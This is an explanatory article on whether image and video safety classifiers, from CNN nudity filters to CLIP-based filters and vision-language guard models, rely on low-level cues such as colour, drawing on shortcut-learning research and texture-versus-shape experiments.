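# Do image and video safety classifiers rely on low-level visual shortcuts?

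## Harm classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

Social networks, operators of image generators and people who assemble training data need to find pictures that show nudity, violence, self-harm or other prohibited content. Because there are too many pictures for people to check, these groups use harm classifiers, which are models that take an image or a video and return a label, safe or unsafe, or a score for each category of harm. Ideally the output depends on what the picture shows, but it can also come to depend on things that merely tend to accompany harmful pictures, such as a colour, a texture or a woman's face. A classifier that relies on these may do well in tests and then fail on ordinary photographs.

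OpenAI's free moderation service for developers is a typical current example. It accepts text or an image and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The example image in the company's guide, a single frame of a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence. The hate and harassment categories work on text only, so an image sent on its own always scores 0 for them. In 2016 Yahoo released a classifier that, as BigDATAwire (2016) reported, gave each picture one score from 0 to 1 for being NSFW ("not safe for work", the internet's label for mostly sexual material). The same kind of model can also be used on video in a per-frame checker, which scores each frame and blocks the video if any score is too high.

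The operator of a classifier turns its scores into decisions by setting a threshold and treating any item that scores above it as unsafe. A false positive is a safe item that the classifier labels unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it labels safe. Raising the threshold removes some false positives and adds false negatives. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own child-safety filter, includes tests of rival products. One of them, FalconsAI, was right 91% of the time when it flagged an image as sexual, but it missed over 59% of the sexual images. A low false positive rate (the share of safe items that a classifier labels unsafe) is therefore little evidence by itself that the classifier works well.

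Harm classifiers screen uploads, generated images and training data. The forum program Discourse lets a site's operator set a threshold for each of four categories and can flag posts that exceed it. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that checks each picture before the user sees it and replaces flagged ones with a black image. When classifiers are used to clean training data, which images remain depends heavily on the choice of classifier. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier called LlavaGuard over 7.94 million images, and it flagged 1.2% of them. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers instead cut 14.7% of the pool.

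### Four designs

The oldest design still in wide use is the convolutional network. It slides many small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into scores. Training "end to end" means the developers adjust all the layers together until the scores match the labels on a large set of example images. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), a bias audit of three nudity filters, describes one such network. The network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, scores it in five categories (neutral, drawings, hentai, porn and sexy), and classifies it as NSFW if the porn score exceeds 0.7.

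An approach that takes less compute starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns each image or piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and its training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. To make a harm classifier, developers leave CLIP unchanged and train a small network that takes an image's embedding and returns a score. The version that Leu and colleagues tested has three layers and was trained on roughly 242,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image–text pairs from the web. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* works in the same way, and NVIDIA's *stages.image.filters.nsfw_filter* documents a companion tool that removes images scoring above a chosen threshold from a dataset. Because the small network receives only the embedding and not the pixels, it can't reliably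 tell two pictures apart if CLIP gives them nearly the same embedding.

Stable Diffusion's own filter does without the small network and needs no harm-specific training at all. Its developers computed CLIP text embeddings for a list of forbidden concepts in advance. The filter computes the embedding of each new image and measures its cosine similarity to every concept on the list:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

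Here u is the image embedding, v is a concept embedding, u · v is their dot product and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the similarity to any concept passes its threshold, the filter blocks the image. Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts, while *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports 20, including "nude" and "sex". *UnsafeBench* also describes a hybrid called Q16, which compares the image with just two text embeddings, one for morally positive and one for morally negative pictures. Q16's developers tuned both embeddings on 2,941 labelled images.

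The newest design is the guard model, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together and produces text) used as a harm classifier. In *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025), the model receives an image, a written policy and an instruction to answer Yes or No to whether the image violates the policy. Leaving aside two adjustment constants, the score is the probability the model assigns to Yes divided by the sum of the probabilities it assigns to Yes and No, and the operator can choose any threshold for it. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced a guard model that returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. A more recent guard model from NVIDIA, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), accepts any policy in free text and gives its reasoning only on request, because writing it out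 takes time.

Many guard models barely respond when an operator changes the rules, although they are meant to adapt without retraining. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images under varying policies, chosen so that 262 of the images were allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. The main score gives credit only when a model's verdict on the same image changes correctly with the policy. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, and ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5. The general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, and a guard model that Song and colleagues trained for the task scored 72.1. The policy text therefore had little effect on the verdicts of the two lowest scorers, which depended on either the image or a general lean towards one answer. The test does not show which features of the image, if any, were responsible.

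### Three levels of cue

Two hypothetical photographs show a person in a white shirt with a large red stain. In the first, the stain is blood from a bad cut to the hand, and in the second it is ketchup. OpenAI's violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", so the first picture arguably belongs in it and the second does not, even though the two look very similar.

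The most obvious similarity between the two shirts is that both are red. Colour is a low-level cue, meaning a property of the pixels that can be detected without recognising objects. Contrast, sharpness and texture are also low-level cues. If a classifier's score depended only on the amount of red, both shirts would get the same score.

A contextual cue is a recognisable face, object or setting that often accompanies harmful content but is not itself harmful. In the injury photograph, it might be a kitchen knife on the counter or a paramedic's jacket. Detecting a knife takes far more than measuring colour, but a rule that relies on the knife would still wrongly flag the ketchup photograph if the person in it was using one to cut up a steak.

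Semantic content is what a picture depicts, such as a person who has been hurt or a person who has spilt lunch. Moderation policies are about semantic content.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when the feature it uses no longer accompanies the harm. "Red on clothing means injury" would be a shortcut if nearly all the stained shirts in a developer's collection belonged to injured people. Test images often come from the same collection as the training images, and the classifier would then still score well. "A knife means violence" could also be a shortcut, so shortcuts can involve objects as well as low-level features such as color. Using a low-level cue is not always a fault, since red is real evidence of blood and a human moderator would use it too. It becomes a problem when red alone determines the classifier's decision, regardless of what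 else is in the picture.

### Why an error is not proof

If a classifier flags the ketchup shirt, its colour could explain the mistake, but so could several more mundane causes.

The policy may be ambiguous, or it may not be the one the critic has in mind. ShieldGemma 2's default policy forbids "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", and under that wording even the shirt from the real injury might be allowed. Google's team relabelled part of the test set of UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues' benchmark of about 10,000 human-labelled images, under their own policies. This left so few unsafe images for violence and dangerous content that they scored those categories by false positives. They also ran LlavaGuard twice on the same images. It flagged 87% of the images that counted as safe on violence under its original policy, and about 60% with Google's policy in the prompt. Because the images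 didn't change, a visual shortcut can't explain the difference.

The label may be wrong. Three of the UnsafeBench researchers did the labelling themselves, using a majority vote when the first two disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some of a classifier's "errors" on such a benchmark will therefore be cases where another careful person would have agreed with the classifier. Models now produce labels too. Gemini 2 Flash produced the training labels for ShieldGemma 2, which can learn any consistent mistake in them.

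A badly set threshold can have the same effect. If a classifier gives the injury shirt 0.9 and the ketchup shirt 0.4, it separates the two well, but an operator whose threshold is 0.3 will still block both. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user described an image that the service had flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. We can't tell from the flag whether the model was at fault or the threshold was just low. Thresholds can also make published results hard to compare. On the sexual category of UnsafeBench, the ShieldGemma Team reported an F1 (a combined measure of how many flags are right and how many unsafe images the model catches) of 64.2 for their model, while Panchal and colleagues measured 76.68 for the same model. They suggest that the threshold, the prompt or the make-up of the test set might explain the difference.

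Poor image quality is the last of these explanations. Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images and set aside 2,786 that they could not label safe or unsafe, for example because they were blurry. A person might not be able to tell ketchup from blood in a blurred photograph either. Classifiers also shrink their input, to 224 by 224 pixels for the CLIP filters above, which may remove the details that distinguish the two stains.

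A correct verdict proves just as little. If a classifier flags the injury shirt because of the red, the benchmark records a success.

### What would count as proof

To show that a classifier relies on a cue, researchers must change only that cue and find that the verdict changes. They can test this with a counterfactual pair, two images that are identical except for one deliberately edited feature. For example, they could edit a photograph of a ketchup stain on a shirt so that the stain looks like mustard, leaving its shape and everything else unchanged. Both images show a harmless spill, so if the classifier flags only the red one, colour made the difference. The opposite test starts with a photograph of an injury and converts it to grey. If people still recognise the injury but the classifier no longer flags it, the classifier needed the colour to detect the harm.

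It is hard to change only the cue. People have to confirm that the edited picture still depicts the same thing. Editing software can also leave traces of its own, so a sensible experiment includes an edit of similar size somewhere irrelevant, such as the wall behind the person. It helps to compare scores as well as labels, over many pairs, because a drop from 0.71 to 0.69 means little but flips the label at a threshold of 0.7.

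Qu and colleagues came fairly close to this standard in one small experiment. They took real photographs that classifiers had correctly flagged, used an image generator to redo them in an oil-painting style, and discarded the results whose content had changed. For the 17 remaining photographs, the classifiers generally did worse as the painted style grew stronger. This is good evidence that the photographic look of the images mattered, but weaker evidence about any particular cue, because an oil-painting effect changes colour, texture and edges at once.

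### Three checkers on the same 400 images

Current classifiers differ widely in how often they match human judgement, even when they only have to label an image safe or unsafe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three candidates for an automatic checker to use in a study of image generators. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a checker from an earlier study called *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

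The three classifiers are built quite differently. Stable Diffusion's filter compares embeddings with forbidden concepts. The *Unsafe Diffusion* checker puts five small classifiers, one per category of harm, on top of CLIP. These were trained on only 800 generated images. OpenAI built its model on GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

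The gaps between them do not measure shortcuts. Leng and colleagues defined unsafe content as sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter mainly targets sexual images. It may pass a picture of a stabbing simply because nobody built it to catch stabbings. OpenAI's model doesn't cover every category either, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists hate as a category for text only. An agreement rate also combines false positives and false negatives, and it depends on the mix of images. If 59% of the sample had been safe, a checker that passed everything would also have scored 59.0%.

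The *Unsafe Diffusion* checker uses the same five categories as Leng and colleagues, so missing coverage is unlikely to explain its 106 disagreements. Too little training data, a poor threshold, or a shortcut could explain them. Finding out would require edited versions of those images. Leng and colleagues did not need to make them because they only had to pick the best of three checkers.

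## How training data teaches a shortcut

Training images are labeled safe or unsafe, without a reason. If red appears in most of the unsafe images and few of the safe ones, the classifier may learn a rule based on either redness or injuries.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over position, although people assume the task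 is about shape.

Only some of the possible decision rules fit the training images. Some of these amount to memorising the examples and fail on any new picture. The others also work on new pictures from the same source, and they include both the intended rule and the shortcuts. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the intended rule from the shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers count a feature as a shortcut if small adversarial changes to the input can break it.

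### Simplicity bias

Position and shape both fit the star and moon pictures perfectly, so fit alone can't explain why the network learned position. Simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules, partly explains it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the boundary between two classes needs. In its example of telling white swans from bears, a simple rule about colour misclassifies only polar bears, while a rule about shape gets nearly everything right but needs a more complicated boundary.

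Researchers tested the strength of the bias with images that placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always had a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard convolutional networks all reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their outputs, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could learn from the photographs, since one of them scored 95.4% when only the photographs indicated the class.

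In that experiment, the digit predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also tested a less reliable feature, using synthetic numerical data instead of images. A simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and several complex features each predicted it correctly 100% of the time. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and got about 5% of the test examples wrong. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the complex ones and made no errors.

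*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism that could lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut. Training reduces error by adjusting the network's weights in many small steps, and the examples the network still gets wrong drive most of each step. Once the network can classify an example correctly using a quickly learned feature, that example contributes little more, and the slower features in it get too little signal to develop. In a harm classifier, the network might learn early on to classify most of the training pictures by the color red, which would leave few pictures from which it could learn what a wound looks like.

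The bias does not always make networks ignore the harder feature completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked digits and photographs and, using a method based on the top-ranked components of a network, finds networks that use the photograph. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias in tasks where fine texture is the best evidence. Networks in those tasks learned from a few low-frequency patterns, the broad and smooth variations in an image, even though the many fine patterns predicted the label better.

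### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A small cut may be better evidence of an injury than the large stain covering it, but the stain takes up more pixels, so it is probably more available.

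The researchers tested this on synthetic data with two features. The core feature predicted the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more than 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the larger one, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, also relied more on whichever shape was bigger, even when the smaller shape predicted the label better.

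Hermann and colleagues then tested networks on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and land birds mostly against land. As they made the background more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird improved accuracy on these pictures. Removing the colour from the backgrounds did too, so colour was part of what made the background so available.

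### One step of logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how availability can matter so much at the start of training. Let the label y be +1 for a harmful image and −1 for a safe one. Feature j has size a and agrees with the label with probability p, so its value x_j is ay with probability p and −ay otherwise. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_j and adds up the results to get a score s, and a positive score means harmful. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss:

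ln(1 + e^(−ys))

All the weights start at zero, so every score is zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is −½yx_j. The average of yx_j over the training images is pa − (1 − p)a, or a(2p − 1). One gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the weight from zero to

w_j = (η/2) · a(2p − 1)

The feature's contribution to the score is this weight times the feature's size:

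(η/2) · a²(2p − 1)

Size enters twice. A larger feature produces a larger weight, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by the larger feature.

Suppose a colour cue has a = 3 and p = 0.9, while a perfect semantic cue has a = 1 and p = 1. Without the common factor η/2, colour contributes 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and the semantic cue contributes 1. After one step, the classifier therefore follows colour whenever the two cues disagree, which means it makes the same decisions as a rule that uses colour alone. Even a colour cue that agreed with the label only 56% of the time would narrowly outweigh the perfect semantic cue.

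### What the toy model leaves out

Real training takes many more steps, and in this toy model the extra steps eventually correct the classifier's errors. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed the same two-feature task in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Once the classifier has used colour to get the easy images right, the exceptions dominate the gradient and reduce colour's weight. With p = 0.9, colour's contribution levels off at about 1.1 (half the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p)), while the semantic cue's contribution keeps growing until the classifier is right on every image. This recovery is slow because the ratio of colour's contribution to the semantic cue's shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

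The toy model also has no noise, whereas photographs are full of incidental detail. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added 298 noise features to a shortcut and a feature that predicted the label perfectly. The shortcut was ten times as large as the perfect feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it scored under 40% on a test set in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. A harm classifier could similarly learn that red means injury and memorise the particular tablecloths in its few pictures of spilt ketchup. It would then make no training errors, so further training would do little to correct the rule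 about red.

The two cues in a real network also don't have fixed sizes. Colour is present in the raw pixels, while recognising a wound takes several layers of computation that the network has to learn. This difference in availability may matter more than size. Hermann and colleagues found that trained linear models were relatively unbiased, and they proved, under simplifying assumptions, that availability biases a network with a standard nonlinear layer but not a linear network. The factor of 7.2 is therefore an early advantage for colour and doesn't prove that colour will still dominate when training ends.

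*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) revises that account by dropping the simplifying assumption that examples within a group hardly vary. If they vary as much as real images do, even a fully trained linear network gives more weight to the features of the larger group, which in a harm dataset might be the red injuries. Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The network's predictions on test images were closer to the labels implied by the shortcuts than to the true labels. The shortcut labels were less predictive than the true labels but more available.

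### Whether more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network moves from a simple rule to a better one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Apart from a constant, the cost of a rule is

L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images and D is the average number of extra bits per image that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A colour rule has a small L and a large D. To take invented numbers, if a rule about injuries needs 5,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per image, it becomes the cheaper of the two beyond 10,000 images.

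The theory did well in a test on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. With few training images the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, the images had small watermarks whose many patterns were hard to learn but predicted the training labels better than shape did. The networks relied on shape for a while, then switched to the watermarks as the training data grew further. Across all variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

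A bigger dataset may therefore stop a harm classifier from relying on red but leave it relying on something subtler, such as the logo of a website that supplied many of the unsafe pictures. The test used small images and features that the researchers could cleanly separate, so its results don't show how many photographs a real classifier would need. They are consistent with the view of Geirhos and colleagues that scaling up a dataset seldom removes its shortcuts, because large collections have systematic biases too.

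### A red-only rule after deployment

Suppose that red dominates 90% of the harmful images in a training set and 10% of the safe ones. A classifier that flags every red image and nothing else is then 90% accurate on balanced data, where half the images are harmful. Now suppose it is used on 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful. Red dominates 30% of the safe uploads, because people post sunsets and football shirts, and only half of the harmful ones, because many contain no blood. The classifier catches 50 harmful images, misses 50 and wrongly flags 2,970 safe ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 50 out of 3,020, or about 1.7%.

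The shortcut accounts for only part of this, because when harm is rare, even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. In the middle row of the table, harm is rare but red is as informative as it was in training, which separates the two effects.

| 10,000 images | Harmful images caught | Safe images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, red as in training | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% |
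| 1% harmful, red as in training | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1% harmful, red less informative | 50 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 | 1.7% |

Precision is low mainly because harmful images are rare. The broken correlation between red and harm also triples the false alarms and raises the share of harmful images missed from 10% to 50%. A moderator would have to review about 60 flagged pictures to find a harmful one, and would still not find the 50 that the rule missed. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because a red-only rule can't rank one red picture above another.

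### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations exist in the world, such as blood being red or cows usually standing on grass. Networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach for this reason. Other correlations come from how people assemble a dataset. If the unsafe pictures come from one source and the safe ones from another, any difference between the sources predicts the label. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), ViSU, a training set for making CLIP safer, takes its safe images from a photo collection and its unsafe ones from an image generator. A classifier could therefore separate them by learning to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Datasets of violent video can have the same flaw if the violent and peaceful clips come from different kinds of footage.

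Even very crude properties of a picture can carry information about its label. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for cues to gender in COCO and OpenImages, two widely used photo collections. They trained classifiers to predict whether annotations described the person in a picture as male or female, and then removed more and more of the picture. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, so 50% is chance.

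On the full COCO images the AUC was 93.4%. With a rectangle covering the person, it was still 70.8% on COCO and about 63% on OpenImages. When the researchers shrank the COCO images to 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was 61.9% in colour but only 51.9% in grey, so nearly all the remaining information at that size was in the colour. Images of just 7 by 7 pixels gave 59.2% on COCO and 63.9% on OpenImages. The researchers also reduced each picture to its average red, green and blue values, and a logistic regression on those three numbers still reached 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on OpenImages. They suggest this works because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with generally lighter skin.

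An AUC of 58% is weak, and a network with access to the whole picture would have much better cues to use. Meister and colleagues caution that a model trained for another task may not pick up these artefacts. But they did show that the artefacts are in the data, in places where few developers would think to look. Their result is also relevant to nudity filters. If a developer's unsafe pictures are mostly of women and the safe ones are not, then any feature that correlates with pictures of women, even the average colour, becomes slightly predictive of "unsafe".

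Test sets can be just as lopsided. In *Nudity detection in AI* (2018), Terence Eden, a former nudity moderator for the phone company Vodafone, examined 180 images that DataTurks had used to compare moderation services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Half were nude and half were safe. All the nude images were of women, and he counted only 15 with non-white women, against about 31 with blondes. The comparison therefore could not show whether any service recognised a naked man.

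Eden also objected to the set's size and asked for hundreds of thousands of images, which is more than are needed to estimate overall accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 180 images and under 1 point with 5,000. The set's make-up is the more serious fault, because adding thousands of similar images would shrink the margin of error but still leave out the men.

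### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

Developers usually collect one pool of images, label it and split it at random into a training set and a test set. A random split is a good way to detect memorisation, but it also gives both sets about the same correlations. If red dominates 90% of the harmful training images and 10% of the safe ones, the proportions in the test set will be about the same. A rule that labels an image harmful whenever red dominates will therefore score about 90% on both sets.

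Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It performed well until researchers tried it on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make a prediction. A random split puts scans from every hospital into both the training and test sets, so the token was as useful in the test as in training.

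In principle, an ordinary test set can reveal the shortcut, because the red-only rule misclassifies every image in the 10% where red and harm don't go together. Average accuracy over the whole set hides these errors, but a developer would see them by reporting accuracy separately for safe images with a lot of red and harmful images with little. The developer would need to suspect red already and have enough of these exceptions to measure. If red had appeared in every harmful image and no safe one, the rule would have scored 100% and there would have been no exceptions to examine.

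Testing a classifier on a collection from another source can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is, but only if the new collection lacks the correlation. Meister and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO pictures with the person covered and then tested it on OpenImages. Its AUC fell from 70.7% to 60.7%, still well above chance, so the two collections shared some background cues. Two sets of harmful images from the web could also share cues, and a classifier that relied on them would do well on both.

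## Testing general image models by removing colour, texture or shape

Researchers can also look for a shortcut by editing test images so that a suspected cue disappears or points to the wrong answer. They developed many of these methods on general image models, which name the main object in a photograph. Most of these models learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant". Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether such models recognise objects by texture or by shape. The disagreement is largely about what the experiments measure.

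### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and convolutional networks (CNNs) pictures that had one object's shape and another's texture, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with a style-transfer program, which redraws one picture in the look of another. The program combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles.

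Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues set aside the answers that matched neither cue and calculated what share of the rest followed shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. Three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

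The texture bias seemed to come from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels. When it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the right category was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, this fell to 10.0%. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using the shapes of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that standard networks classify objects by local texture, and suggested that this might be a shortcut.

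### What the cue-conflict images measured

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to this design. First, style transfer copied colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, and some of the source pictures showed many copies of a whole object, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised a bottle rather than a texture. Second, the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave CNNs more evidence for the texture category because they add up local evidence from all over a picture. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards matching shapes.

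People may also have chosen shape because they couldn't make out the texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that participants still had a shape bias of about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them, in a control experiment, to go by texture and ignore shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the cues in the images. Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures.

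The shape-bias ratio also doesn't show how often a network's prediction matches either the shape or the texture. A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that matches them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues found that when CNN predictions could come from all the ImageNet categories, the top prediction matched the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, and matched neither in most of them.

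Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures that each isolate one cue, using categories that people easily recognise by that cue, such as hourglasses for shape and brain coral for texture. A network's score for a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the right category's rank among all the network's possible answers. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score on these pictures, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues, but because the two cues don't compete within a picture, the test measures which cues the network can use, not which one it would follow in a conflict.

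The three objections rest on a distinction between preference and reliance. A cue-conflict image shows which of two conflicting cues a network follows, which may just be the more prominent one. It doesn't show how much the network depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph. A harm classifier could follow redness whenever redness and injury conflict and still detect a wound in a black-and-white picture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) accordingly reports its own cue-conflict results as a shift in preference towards shape and does not claim that reliance on texture fell.

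### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance with a suppression test, in which researchers remove one kind of cue and see how much performance falls. Their measure is relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the edited images / accuracy on the original images

A relative accuracy of 1 means that the edit did not change the model's accuracy. Converting the photographs to greyscale removed colour. A bilateral filter reduced texture by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths away fine detail but keeps strong edges. Cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them disrupted shape. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 3 by 3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up an object's overall outline (its global shape) but can leave a head or a wheel in one piece. A 6 by 6 grid leaves pieces about 37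 pixels wide, which also breaks up many of those parts (local shape).

To check that each edit removed the intended cue, the researchers compared 800 ImageNet photographs before and after editing. They measured texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and by how much of the image's signal lies in its finest detail. They measured shape by how closely the edges in the edited picture matched the original ones. On a scale where the original image scores 1, the bilateral filter reduced texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. A simple box blur removed more texture, leaving 0.19, but it also reduced shape to 0.36. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid reduced shape to 0.18 and left texture at 1.00. (The texture scale stops at 1, so it can't register the extra fine detail that the cuts add.)

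The filter removed about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed over four-fifths of the shape, so the shuffling was a much stronger edit.

Twenty people took part, using 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. As in the older experiment they saw each picture for a fifth of a second, but they chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". Nobody saw the same photograph in two versions. The networks classified the same photographs under the same edits, with these results:

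| Relative accuracy (%) | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
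| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. If it had recognised objects mainly by texture, it should have done well on the shuffled pictures, which kept nearly all their texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the apparent texture bias in the cue-conflict experiment may have been a reliance on local shape.

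The models in the table relied little on colour to name everyday objects, and removing it reduced accuracy the least for every model. The standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, and even MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, kept 86%.

Training can reduce the reliance on local shape without a change of architecture. The same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape when it was trained with a newer recipe, which had a longer schedule and altered the training pictures in more varied ways. Newer training isn't always enough, though, as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate recipes and kept under 25%.

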